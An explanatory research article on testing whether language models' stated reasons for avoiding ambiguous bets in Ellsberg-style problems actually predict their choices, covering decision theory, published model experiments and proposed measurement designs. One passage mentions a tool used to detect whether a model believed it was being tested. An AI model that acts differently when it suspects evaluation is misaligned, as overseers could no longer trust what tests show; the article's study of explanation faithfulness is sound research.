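# Testing whether AI systems' stated reasons for avoiding ambiguity predict their choices under intervention

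## Ambiguity, reasons for avoiding it, and what a test of those reasons must show

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A bet on a fair coin is risky but not ambiguous, because the bettor knows that the chance of winning is one half. A bet on a stranger's bent coin is ambiguous because the bettor doesn't know the chance of winning. People tend to choose bets with known chances even when nothing suggests that the ambiguous bet is worse, and language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) often do the same. Models will also give a reason for their choice when asked. That reason may describe what produced the choice, or it may be a plausible explanation that had no part in producing it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires an experiment that changes whatever the reason cites and checks whether the choice changes as the reason implies.

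Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, gave GPT-4 (a 2023 version, since superseded) a problem about an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are yellow or black in unknown proportions. GPT-4 had to choose between a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn and one that pays $100 if a yellow ball is drawn. It chose red. It explained that red had a one-in-three chance of winning, while yellow's chance could be as high as two thirds or as low as zero if all 60 balls were black. It therefore called red "the safer choice".

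Every number in that explanation is right, and a careful person might well give the same one, but the worst case may have had nothing to do with the choice. The urn is a famous puzzle, and Nobandegani and colleagues warn that their examples may have been in GPT-4's training data, so the model may have reproduced the usual answer. Or it may have avoided the ambiguous option because information was missing, however mild the worst case. Either of these could have led to the same choice and the same explanation.

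### Ellsberg's two problems

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty by whether objective probabilities exist, either from calculation or from recorded frequencies (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*). Knight thought that people without such probabilities would still form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described two problems in which many people do not behave this way.

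The first has two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of the drawn ball pays 100 dollars. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. Yet they would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and they would also rather bet on black from Urn II than on black from Urn I. Suppose such a person did have a probability *r* for drawing red from Urn I. Then:

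- preferring red from Urn II means ½ > *r*;
- preferring black from Urn II means ½ > 1 − *r*, and so *r* > ½.

No number satisfies both lines. The contradiction requires both colours, because someone who turned down only red from Urn I might believe that the urn is short of red balls. Ellsberg also did not let people pick colour and urn freely. Anyone who chooses the colour by tossing a fair coin has a chance of exactly one half of winning from Urn I, whatever is in it.

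Ellsberg's second problem is the one that GPT-4 received, with yellow and black swapped. It needs a single urn and four bets.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1/3 |
| 2 | yellow | between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | red or black | between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | yellow or black | 2/3 |

The usual pattern is to take bet 1 over bet 2, and bet 4 over bet 3. All four bets pay the same prize, so a person who maximizes expected utility just takes the bet more likely to win. Write *R*, *Y* and *B* for that person's probabilities of the three colours:

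- bet 1 over bet 2 means *R* > *Y*;
- bet 4 over bet 3 means *Y* + *B* > *R* + *B*, and so *Y* > *R*.

Again there is no solution. The *B* cancels because black wins in both of the last two bets, and an outcome that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Leonard Savage made this one of the axioms of his theory of rational choice, as part of what he called the sure-thing principle. In the human data that Nobandegani and colleagues cite, about 60 percent of participants chose bet 1 over bet 2, and about 72 percent chose bet 4 over bet 3. GPT-4 made the majority choice in both pairs.

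Ellsberg reported, from what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices after seeing the contradiction, which suggests that the pattern was not due to carelessness. Many also still preferred to bet on red from Urn II when it held only 49 red balls to 51 black, so they were not just breaking ties but were willing to accept slightly worse than even odds in order to know them.

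The algebra shows that no single set of probabilities lies behind these choices, but it does not show what explains them. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment very close to Ellsberg's design. Its subjects chose much as Ellsberg's did, but none of the classical models of ambiguity aversion can account for their choices in this version. This is a good reason to distinguish two terms. *Ambiguity avoidance* is the behaviour of choosing the option with known odds. *Ambiguity aversion* is a preference against unknown odds, which is only one possible explanation of that behaviour.

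People also differ a great deal. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed how 154 subjects divided money among three assets, one with a known one-in-three chance of paying and two with unknown chances. On average the subjects were mildly averse to ambiguity. But a model that weighs the worst and best uncertain payoffs separately better explained the choices of 43 percent of them, and a model with one fixed probability for each asset better explained the choices of 45 percent. By contrast, most language models in *Sparks of Rationality*, a 2026 comparison of human and model choices, chose the known gamble almost every time.

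### The worst-case rule

GPT-4's explanation resembles a well-known decision rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences amount to judging every option by its worst admissible probability. The decision-maker has a whole set *C* of probability distributions that might be right, and values an option *f* at

J(f) = min { ∫ u(f) dP : P ∈ C }

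Here *u* is the utility of each outcome. An agent following the rule computes each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If winning counts as 1 and losing as 0, these lowest values are the lower ends of the ranges in the table, which are 1/3 for bet 1, 0 for bet 2, 1/3 for bet 3 and 2/3 for bet 4. The agent therefore chooses bets 1 and 4, the pattern that no single probability distribution allows.

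Ellsberg had proposed a less extreme version of the maxmin rule. His decision-maker has a best estimate of the probabilities and a degree of confidence in it, ρ, and scores each option as ρ times its expected value on the best estimate plus (1 − ρ) times its lowest expected value. This reduces to ordinary expected utility when ρ = 1 and to the maxmin rule when ρ = 0.

"The worst case" can therefore mean several things, and a model's stated reason may not specify which. It could mean the worst payout, but Ellsberg ruled that out because the worst payout is zero dollars for all four bets and so cannot favour any of them. It could also mean the lowest possible chance of winning, as in the formula, or that the model expects few yellow balls. Ellsberg called his rule "conservatism, not pessimism", because a person who follows it gives the worst case extra weight without expecting it to happen.

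The rule also makes testable predictions. Suppose the prompt guarantees that between 20 and 40 of the balls are yellow. The middle of the range is still 30, but the lowest chance of winning on yellow rises from 0 to 2/9. A model that strictly follows the worst-case rule should value the yellow bet more than before but still choose red, because 2/9 is less than 1/3. In Ellsberg's version, with ρ at one quarter, the score of the yellow bet triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which is also less than 1/3. A tester who recorded only the choice would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the worst case had never mattered. The model's *matching probability* should rise, however. This is the known chance of winning at which the model is indifferent between a bet with that chance and the yellow bet.

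The same example has a second difficulty. If the range stays centred on 30 balls, raising its lower end also narrows it, which supplies information. This edit should therefore make a model more willing to choose yellow whether it had avoided yellow because information was missing or because of the worst case, so the edit alone cannot separate the two reasons.

### Instrumental and terminal avoidance

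In *instrumental avoidance*, a person avoids unknown odds because they expect them to lead to some further harm, such as being cheated. Ellsberg noticed that a subject can always wonder whether the experimenter has rigged the urn, and if so, how. For example, someone might turn down Urn I because the person who filled it also has to pay out the prize. If somebody with no stake in the bet fills the urn instead, that motive disappears, and the avoidance should too.

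*Terminal avoidance* is avoiding ambiguity for its own sake, even when the ambiguity does no further harm. A clear example would be someone who insists on known odds even though the ambiguous option is at least as good whatever the urn contains, and sometimes better. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* reports an experiment in which 708 Americans faced choices of this kind for real money.

The worst-case reason is harder to classify. It sounds instrumental because the chooser wants to avoid a bad result. But Ellsberg's conservative chooser does not expect that result, and giving it extra weight because the odds are unknown comes close to disliking unknown odds as such.

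### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if a reader finds it a believable reason for the choice, and *faithful* if it names what actually influenced the choice. It can be one without the other. For its second choice, GPT-4 picked yellow or black over red or black and explained that 60 winning balls gave it a higher chance. Nobandegani and colleagues note that this is a mistake, because red or black could have anywhere from 30 to 90 winning balls, so neither bet is sure to have the better odds. The explanation fails to justify the choice, but it may still be faithful, since miscounting is a common cause of choices. If it is faithful, the choice was not ambiguity aversion, because the model took the bet it had calculated to be more likely to win. For this reason, Nobandegani and colleagues advise caution about the label "ambiguity aversion".

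The original problem combines the low worst case, the missing information and the familiar wording. Every account of the model's choice predicts that it will take red, so running the same prompt again can't distinguish between them, and neither can rereading the model's explanation. The accounts make different predictions only when one of these features changes and the others stay the same.

Research on the inner workings of models already uses this standard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it first represented "Texas" and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This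 test could have exposed a wrong explanation because its result did not depend on the explanation. The same logic applies to testing stated reasons, although this experiment did not involve bets and edited the model's internal state, whereas a test of stated reasons would edit the prompt.

Šekrst and Geld also show how such a test can prove too little. They mainly discuss a tool that translates a model's internal states into English. Its developers used it to look for signs that a model believed it was being tested. When they made prompts more realistic, the tool's readings changed as expected. But the readings would have changed in the same way if they reflected a state that only tracked how artificial the prompts looked, so the result did not confirm that the model held such a belief. Narrowing the range of yellow balls has the same weakness as a test.

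A test supports a stated reason only if the choice, or the matching probability, moves in the direction that the reason implies. Because models can react to almost any rewording, it must also move further than it does after a control edit, which is a change of similar length and place that leaves every cited reason intact. The test also needs at least one edit for which rival reasons predict a different result. An unchanged choice does not rule out the stated reason. If the worst case and the missing information are each enough to make a model choose red, removing one of them leaves the choice the same even though both influenced it.

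### How much direct evidence there is

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run this whole test on a language model, which would mean measuring its avoidance of ambiguity, collecting its reasons, specifying what each reason predicts, changing what the reasons cite, and comparing the result with the predictions. Some studies have done parts of it. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) put an Ellsberg question to language models and asked for a choice, a confidence level, an explanation and the reasoning, but it did not test the reasons. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) intervened by steering models towards sadness, which made two of the smaller ones, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, more neutral about ambiguity. This shows that something other than the bet can shift the choice, but the study did not remove anything that a model had given as its reason.

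Nobandegani and colleagues came closest. They told GPT-4 that it could ignore any outcome that two options share. In the second choice, the model then crossed out black on both sides, which left red against yellow, and switched to the bet on red or black. This made its two choices consistent, but GPT-4 had now taken the ambiguous bet, whose chance of winning could be as low as one third, over a certain two-thirds chance. Its stated reason was that red offered a guaranteed 30 balls in 90. The prompt gave GPT-4 a new way to reason about the bets but did not change their worst cases, so whether the worst case originally made it choose red is still an open question.

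## Measuring whether a model avoids ambiguity at all

A tester can only study why a model avoids ambiguity if the model does avoid it. The measurement must also be able to show a decrease in avoidance, or an intervention that works will appear to have failed. Experiments on language models have found much apparent avoidance, but each left another explanation open. Most of the models also chose the known odds almost every time, so a reason could have become half as strong without visibly changing their choices.

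### What the published experiments found

*Behavioral Economics of AI* tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B on a version of Ellsberg's two-urn problem with a $20 prize. In a single prompt, the model chose an urn for a bet on red and then an urn for a bet on black. Each model received the prompt 100 times, and in all 400 responses the models chose the urn with the known mix of colours for both bets. Of the study's sixteen classic questions about judgment and choice, this was the only one on which all four models gave the typical human answer every time.

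These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers collected the responses in 2024, so current models may behave differently. The 400 responses are also weaker evidence than 400 people making the same choice, because each model answered one fixed wording repeatedly, with some randomness in its output. By the usual calculation, 100 out of 100 means the true rate for that wording is probably at least 96 percent, but another wording might produce a different rate.

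The prompt asked each model for an explanation and for a label of its reasoning as more intuitive or more analytical. Across the study's preference questions and all twelve models, responses labelled analytical were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. The ambiguity question could not show this link in the four models above because their choices never varied.

*Sparks of Rationality* tested smaller and mostly newer models, including Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B. A sample prompt offers a choice between a "known urn" with 25 red and 25 black balls and an "unknown urn" with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball from either urn wins $30. The researchers varied the prize, randomised the order of the options and used several templates for the wording. Most of the models still chose the known urn almost every time, whatever the prize.

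Earlier research cited in the paper found that people tend to avoid ambiguity more as the stakes rise. A model that already picks the known urn almost every time cannot show such an increase, so its stable choices do not mean that stakes are irrelevant to it. Stakes did affect Qwen3-4B's choices after sadness steering made it more neutral toward ambiguity, with its choices of the known urn falling most for the larger prizes. Describing the sadness in the prompt, instead of changing the model's internal activity, made it choose the known urn slightly more often.

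A version of Olmo3-7B that answers without first reasoning looked like an exception because it seemed neutral between the urns, but the researchers found that it was mostly following the order of the options. Since the order was random, it chose the known urn about half the time, as a neutral model would. If the known urn had always come first, a model that always took the first option would have seemed to avoid ambiguity completely.

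*Behavioral Economics of AI* always put the known urn first. If a model had no preference between the urns and took the first option whenever two seemed equally good, then in all 100 runs it would have given the answers that the study counts as ambiguity aversion.

The order of the options is unlikely to explain the near-ceiling results in *Sparks of Rationality*, because it was randomized. But in the sample prompt, only a red ball pays, so a model may have avoided the unknown urn because it expected few red balls there. *Behavioral Economics of AI* addressed this by asking about both colours. Each study has a check the other lacks, but they used different models, so no model faced both checks. Neither prompt let the model answer that it had no preference.

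In the older experiment by Nobandegani and colleagues, GPT-4 cited the worst case as its reason for choosing red. They also gave GPT-4 the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which every probability is known. In one of them, most people take a certain $2,400 over a gamble that is worth $2,409 on average but has a 1 percent chance of paying nothing. GPT-4 calculated the averages and took the gamble, so its preference for known odds in Ellsberg's problem was probably not a general dislike of risk. GPT-4 also doesn't always copy the majority human answer to a famous puzzle, although it may have copied a textbook solution here.

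Nobandegani and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0, but GPT-4's answers still varied between runs. The choices they report were more frequent than chance would explain, but some runs contained faulty reasoning. The permission to ignore shared outcomes, which the researchers call the invariance principle, was also enough to change GPT-4's second choice. The level of avoidance therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a tester should measure it with the same prompt format that the later interventions will use.

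### Why a choice rate does not reveal its cause

Suppose a model picks the known urn 88 percent of the time. It may dislike ambiguity, but it may also expect the other urn to be short of winning balls, and some of its choices may just be noise. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, explains why choices alone can fail to separate these possibilities. He assumes that an agent gives each option a value and tends to pick the option with the highest value, but not always. For two bets with the same prize, his rule gives the chance of picking the known bet as

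P(known) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(p − v)))

Here *p* is the known chance of winning, *v* is the value of the ambiguous bet on the same scale, and α is the agent's sensitivity to the difference. The agent picks at random when α = 0 and picks the better option more consistently as α grows.

When *p* is 0.5, an agent with α = 20 and *v* = 0.4 picks the known bet 88 percent of the time. Its *v* may be 0.4 because it believes that 40 percent of the balls are winners, or because it thinks that anywhere from 40 to 60 percent could be winners and follows the worst-case rule. An agent that dislikes ambiguity more (*v* = 0.3) but chooses less consistently (α = 10) also picks the known bet 88 percent of the time.

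Asking about both colours helps test whether an agent avoids the ambiguous urn because it expects few red balls. An agent with that belief should usually choose the ambiguous urn when black wins, whereas an agent that follows the worst-case rule avoids it whichever colour wins.

But this only works if the agent's belief about the urn stays fixed. The agent might expect the urn to hold more losing balls than winning ones, whichever colour it bets on. Helzner's statistical model allows such beliefs because it can fit a separate belief to each gamble, so it can represent an ambiguity-averse agent as having pessimistic beliefs and a high α. If no set of beliefs reproduces the agent's choices, the estimate of α drops, as if the agent were choosing more randomly. Helzner concludes that a test for ambiguity aversion needs a model with an explicit parameter for it, such as the weight an agent puts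 on the worst case.

He fitted his own model to choices that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made among urn gambles with three levels of ambiguity. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 cut GPT-4o's estimated α from about 110 to about 52, which means that GPT-4o followed expected utility less closely. Claude's estimates showed no clear trend. The drop in α is not evidence for or against ambiguity aversion, and the analysis pooled the three levels of ambiguity, which would blur any effect of ambiguity.

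In the experiment, one call to the language model wrote an assessment of each gamble, and another call chose between gambles based on these assessments. If an assessment makes an ambiguous gamble sound dangerous, the model may reject the gamble because of the assessment's wording rather than because the odds are missing. A test of stated reasons should skip the assessments and describe both urns directly in the prompt that asks for the choice.

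### Writing the question

The measurement should start with a question that involves no ambiguity. The tester offers two urns with known contents, one with 60 winning balls in 100 and one with 40, and checks that the model takes the better one. Some models might fail. In the risk experiments of *Sparks of Rationality*, the gamble was worth up to 15 percent more or less than the sure amount, and models that answered without reasoning often took it at nearly the same rate whether it was worth more or less. If a model barely responds to known odds, its choice between known and unknown odds is weak evidence of whether it avoids ambiguity.

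Every question should then appear twice, with the options swapped. Randomizing the order keeps position bias from being mistaken for ambiguity avoidance, but a model that chooses only by position will still look neutral, as Olmo3-7B did. Such a model will pick a different option when the order is swapped, so the tester can detect and exclude it. Helzner presented each problem in three arrangements because preliminary runs had shown a position bias. He also recorded unreadable answers as missing instead of assigning them to a default option.

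The tester should also vary the winning colour, with red winning in half the runs and black in the other half. The names "known urn (50/50)" and "unknown urn" repeat the feature that the experiment is about, so neutral names such as "the oak box" and "the pine box" are better, as long as the tester also swaps which box has the known odds.

A model may remember the answer to Ellsberg's problem, so Nobandegani and colleagues recommend finding new, unpublished problems in which people show the paradox and giving them to the model. A new version should keep the structure of the problem and drop the familiar details. For example, one depot might hold 80 sealed crates, 40 with blue tiles and 40 with green. A second depot also holds 80 crates of blue or green tiles, but nobody has recorded the mix. The model picks a depot, a clerk opens one of its crates at random, and the model wins a voucher if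 the tiles are blue.

If the model avoids ambiguity much less with the crates than with the urns, familiarity probably contributed to its avoidance with the urns. The tester needs several new stories to establish this, because crates and clerks may have effects of their own. No story should hint that one colour is more common or that someone had a bad reason for leaving the mix unrecorded.

The model should also be able to answer that it has no preference, because a forced choice records a preference even when the model is indifferent. Answers of "indifferent" need checking too, since they may not mean that the model values the options equally. *Sparks of Rationality* includes the reasoning of Qwen3-8B on two questions that allowed this answer. For a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, the reasoning gave long arguments for both options without settling on either, and the model answered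 "Indifferent". For a choice between $20 and $30, the reasoning kept returning to "Indifferent" on the grounds that an AI cannot receive money.

An answer of "indifferent" can mean that the model rated two options equally, could not decide between them, or treated the question as not applying to it. Adding a few winning balls to one urn helps distinguish the first case from the other two, because a model that rated the urns equally should now choose the improved one. If a model still answers "indifferent" after the known urn goes from 50 winning balls to 60, its answer probably had nothing to do with the value of the bets.

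### Finding the matching probability

Even a carefully written choice between a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning and one with unknown odds only shows which bet the model prefers, not by how much. To measure this, the tester lowers the known chance until the model stops preferring that bet. The chance at that point is the *matching probability*. In a symmetric two-colour bet, 0.5 minus the matching probability is the *ambiguity premium*, the chance of winning that the model gives up to avoid ambiguity.

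Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, used this approach with people. They looked for the known probability of drawing a red ball at which each subject was indifferent between a risky bet and an ambiguous one, then compared these probabilities with the predictions of several decision rules. To their surprise, the rule that treats unknown chances as equal did better than its rivals, including the worst-case rule, and ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect. A forced choice can't show whether the effect is that small, because someone who would give up one percentage point of winning probability to avoid ambiguity and someone who would give up twenty both choose the known urn.

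An invented example shows how much this matters for an intervention. Both urns hold 100 balls, the prize is $30, and the tester lowers the number of winning balls in the known urn in steps of five. The tester then removes something the model gave as its reason and repeats the measurement. The percentages come from the formula above with α = 40.

| Winning balls in the known urn | Model picks the known urn, before the change | Model picks the known urn, after the change |
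|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 98% |
| 45 | 100% | 88% |
| 40 | 98% | 50% |
| 35 | 88% | 12% |
| 30 | 50% | 2% |
| 25 | 12% | 0% |

Before the change, the model is indifferent between the urns when the known urn has 30 winning balls, so its matching probability is 0.30 and its ambiguity premium is 0.20. It gives up $6 of expected winnings to avoid the unknown urn. After the change, the matching probability is 0.40 and the premium is 0.10, so the intervention has halved the model's avoidance.

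With 35 winning balls in the known urn, the intervention reduces the number of times the model picks that urn in 100 runs from 88 to 12. With 50 winning balls, as in the standard question, the number would fall only from about 100 to about 98, which could easily be chance. A tester who used only the standard question would naturally conclude that the stated reason had no influence.

The tester should find a matching probability for each colour and average the two. Suppose the model is indifferent at 0.35 when red wins and at 0.55 when black wins. The red bet alone would give a premium of 0.15, but much of that comes from the model expecting more black balls than red. The average is 0.45, so the premium is 0.05. A model with a fixed belief about the urn and no dislike of ambiguity would have matching probabilities that add to 1, such as 0.4 and 0.6, and a premium of zero.

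Both bets pay the same prize, so the value a model places on money cancels out of the comparison. Measuring the premium also avoids the ceiling in the stake-size results. A model that takes the known urn every time at 50 winning balls, whether the prize is $3 or $3,000, may still have a premium of 0.05 for the small prize and 0.20 for the large one.

The method assumes that the model switches only once as the known odds improve. A model that switches back and forth between the urns has no clear matching probability, and an average would hide this. One of the consistency tests in *Sparks of Rationality* applied the same principle by raising the probability of a good outcome from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5 and counting multiple switches against the model.

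Some models may switch abruptly from one option to the other. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, its choices between a sure amount and a gamble flipped almost completely around the point where the two had the same expected value. If a model always takes the known urn at 35 winning balls and never at 30, the tester should try the numbers in between.

Other models may never switch. If a model still takes the known urn when it holds only 5 winning balls, it may be following a fixed rule such as "pick the option with stated odds". The tester can then report only that the matching probability is below 0.05. Weakening one of the model's reasons is unlikely to shift such a choice gradually, so the tester would learn little about that reason if the choice stayed the same.

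Each question should go into a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Ten wordings, two orders, two winning colours and ten levels of known odds make 400 prompts, and ten runs of each make 4,000 calls. If that costs too much, cutting repeated runs is better than cutting wordings. More runs of one prompt measure the response to that prompt more precisely, but they don't show whether the avoidance persists when the wording changes.

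### A version with tools

Language models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks by calling software tools. A model that avoids an ambiguous urn in a story may not avoid an ambiguous tool during a task. The proposed tests below would measure whether it does.

In the simplest test, an agent has to convert a file with one of two tools. One tool's documentation gives a failure rate of 20 percent. The other's describes the same function but gives no failure rate. Both tools cost the same, take the same time and return the same error message when they fail. The tester records which tool the agent calls, not which one it says it would call. Between runs, the tester swaps the tools' names and their order in the list. The tester should invent the names, because the agent may have learned something about real tools.

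The tester then raises the documented failure rate until the agent changes tools. If the agent switches at 35 percent, that number is not an ambiguity premium, because there is no reason to expect the undocumented tool to fail half the time. The agent may believe that the undocumented tool fails on 35 percent of files, or it may expect 15 percent and accept a failure rate 20 percentage points higher to avoid the uncertainty. It may even be reasonable for the agent to count the missing rate against the tool, since developers may be less likely to publish a bad one.

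A symmetric task restores the benchmark of one half. In one such task, two dispatch tools each send a job to either a north or a south server. The job succeeds only if it reaches the server that holds its data, which is the north server in half the runs and the south server in the other half. One tool sends 50 percent of jobs to each server. The other also uses both servers, but its documentation does not give the proportions. As with the two colours of ball, nothing favours one server over the other.

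The documented tool therefore starts with a failure rate of 50 percent, and the tester raises it in steps by changing the stated proportions. If the agent is indifferent between the tools when that rate reaches 65 percent, it accepts a 35 percent chance of success to avoid the unknown proportions. Its matching probability is 0.35 and its premium is 0.15, measured on the same scale used for the urns.

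The agent should have only one job and one tool call. If it had a series of jobs, it could try the undocumented tool early to learn how well it works, and the value of that information could outweigh its aversion to the missing odds. Some agents will ask the user for the missing proportions or look for a way to test the tool. The tester should record these responses separately, because they are attempts to remove the ambiguity before choosing.

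## Collecting and rating the model's reasons

A matching probability shows how strongly a model avoids ambiguity, but not why. To collect the model's reasons, a tester needs a list of explanations worth asking about and a way to ask about them without affecting the model's choice. Psychologists have faced both problems when studying people, and found that the reasons people endorse are not always the ones that change their choices.

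### Six explanations of human avoidance

Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, tested five explanations from earlier research and one of their own in five experiments. The first five definitions below follow *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance* (2022) from Peer Community in Registered Reports (PCI RR), which reviews research plans before data collection. Each explanation also implies something about when people will avoid ambiguity.

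- **Hostile process:** people expect the ambiguous option to be biased against them. They should avoid it less once they see that nobody could have rigged it.
- **Judgement by others:** people expect others to evaluate their choice, so they take the option that is easiest to justify. They should avoid ambiguity more when more people are watching.
- **Later self-judgement:** people expect to look back on the choice themselves and perhaps regret it. They should avoid ambiguity more when they know they will have to look back.
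- **Forced choice:** people find the options equally good and use the known odds as a tie-breaker. A small improvement to the ambiguous option should win them over.
- **General uncertainty avoidance:** people dislike uncertainty of every kind. Those who avoid risk should also avoid ambiguity.
- **Lack of deliberation:** people may not be choosing deliberately at all. If so, they should avoid ambiguity less when they think harder, and any reason they give is one they made up afterwards.

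Only judgement by others had an effect on choices. *Causes of ambiguity aversion* (Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker, 2008) reports that Curley and colleagues increased the number of people watching the decision, and that this raised ambiguity aversion more than anything else they varied. Trautmann and colleagues suggest that observers matter because critics can blame someone who loses an ambiguous bet for choosing without enough information, whereas someone who loses a bet with known odds can put it down to bad luck.

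To test the hostility explanation, Curley and colleagues asked participants to imagine filling the ambiguous bag themselves and to consider whether they could bias it against a player whatever colour the player picked. This is impossible if the player picks after the bag is filled, because fewer red chips means more of the other colour. Participants who worked this out had less reason to be suspicious, but the exercise may have made the others more suspicious by introducing the idea of a rigged bag. Curley and colleagues found no support for the hostility explanation, but these two reactions could have cancelled each other out.

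The result for judgement by others is also limited, because it shows that being watched can increase avoidance, but the avoidance present before observers were added may have had another cause. Rode (1999) counts the 1986 study among several "energetic attempts to eliminate" the pattern, which persisted despite all of them.

Trautmann and colleagues replicated the finding with 41 students and hypothetical prizes. The known bet gave a 50 percent chance of €15, and the ambiguous bet paid €16. Before choosing, 19 of the students had to write down their name and email address, and they read in the instructions that someone from the economics department might ask them to explain their choice. Fifteen of them (79 percent) took the known bet, compared with 11 of the 22 students who gave no personal details (50 percent).

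Anyone who was only breaking a tie should have taken the extra euro, so the tie-breaker explanation does not fit these choices well. However, the sample is small, and Trautmann and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, which would be about 0.06 in a two-sided test. Even the students who gave no details may have imagined someone judging them, and the same researchers removed that possibility in a second experiment.

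### When people rate the reasons

Yiu (2022), in *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, closely repeated the first of the five experiments and adapted two of the others. Yiu planned the study with Gilad Feldman, and PCI RR accepted the plan in June 2022, before they collected any data. The final sample of 804 Americans, recruited online, avoided ambiguity, though the effect was small (Cramér's V = 0.18). Among about 200 of them, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion correlated at 0.38, which is some evidence for general uncertainty avoidance but doesn't show that one causes the other.

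Yiu also reported support for hostility, anticipated regret and evaluation by others as reasons for ambiguity aversion. Curley and colleagues had found support only for evaluation by others. Whether the two studies disagree depends on what Yiu measured.

Yiu and Feldman's *Reply to decision letter #175*, from PCI RR, explains a plan that combined manipulations with ratings. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four conditions and chose once between two bags. One manipulation was a warning that the mix in the ambiguous bag was unknown but "likely to be distributed in a biased manner against you". Participants also said, among other things, whether they thought the ambiguous bag was biased against them and how confident they were. They rated from 0 to 6 how ambiguous each bag was and how justifiable a choice would be to others.

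The large effects that Yiu reports (*d* = 1.43 for regret and *d* = 1.41 for evaluation by others) probably come from these judgements and not from changes in choice. The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, which suits a rating scale better than a single either-or choice. An effect of this size means the average score in one group is higher than about 92 percent of the scores in the other.

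The hostility effect was *h* = 2.66. This statistic compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

This effect size has a maximum of about 3.14, reached when one proportion is 100 percent and the other is zero. If half the participants choose the known bag without a warning and all of them choose it with one, the effect is only 1.57. For the warning to produce an effect of 2.66 by increasing avoidance, fewer than 6 percent of participants could have chosen the known bag without it. That would contradict Yiu's finding that people avoided ambiguity. An effect of 2.66 is easier to explain as a difference in what people believed about the bag.

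If this reading is right, the ratings match the results of the manipulations for judgement by others, which also changed choices in 1986 and in the experiment with 41 students. They do not match for hostility and regret, which people linked strongly to ambiguity in 2022 but which had not changed choices in 1986. People may accept a reasonable explanation when a researcher offers it. The 1986 manipulations may also have been too weak to show a real influence.

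The hostility manipulations in the two studies also differed greatly. The 1986 exercise let people see that nobody could rig the bag, whereas the 2022 warning told them that it probably was rigged. In PCI RR's *Stage 1 Review for Revisiting the psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, Hayley Jach objected that such a warning gives people information about the odds, which makes the bag less ambiguous and the known bag the sensible choice. Yiu and Feldman replied that the warning did not reveal the actual odds, and they added the ambiguity ratings as a check.

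Jach's objection is convincing. A person does not need exact odds to see that a bag biased against them gives less than an even chance of winning. If more people avoided the bag after the warning, that would show that they respond to bad news, but not that suspicion had made them avoid it before. Similarly, telling a language model that someone rigged the urn will probably make it choose the other one, whatever its original reason was. The tester has to remove the suspicion to find out whether it affected the original choice.

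### Asking without changing the choice

Asking a model for reasons can change what it chooses. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models three pairs of gambles with known odds. They asked for a choice alone, with a one-sentence justification, or with a short mathematical justification. They then compared the models' choices with those of an agent that always takes the gamble with the higher expected payoff.

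Most conversational models, which have no special training in mathematical reasoning, behaved more like the payoff-maximizing agent when they had to give a one-sentence justification. Requiring a mathematical justification often made them less like it again. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, because both kinds of justification made it less like the agent. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models barely changed. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think changed substantially with a mathematical justification, but not with a one-sentence justification.

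These gambles involved risk, not ambiguity, so the effect could differ in size for an ambiguous bet. Ge and colleagues also did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it. The order matters because a language model produces its answer from the text that comes before it. An explanation given after a choice can't have influenced that choice, but the request for an explanation could have if the model read it before choosing.

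The students who knew they might have to explain themselves were more likely to take the known bet. A prompt that ends with "choose a box and explain why" puts a model in a similar position, so it may increase the ambiguity avoidance the tester wants to explain. The tester should therefore record the choice first and ask for reasons in a second message, without telling the model beforehand that they will ask.

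Reasons that the model gives before choosing are also useful, but the tester should collect them in separate conversations, because the model has them in context when it chooses and they may influence the choice. To check this, the tester measures the ambiguity premium with and without the request for reasons. If the premium is 0.15 without the request and 0.05 with it, asking for reasons has removed two thirds of the avoidance, and the reasons apply to a different decision from the one the tester set out to explain.

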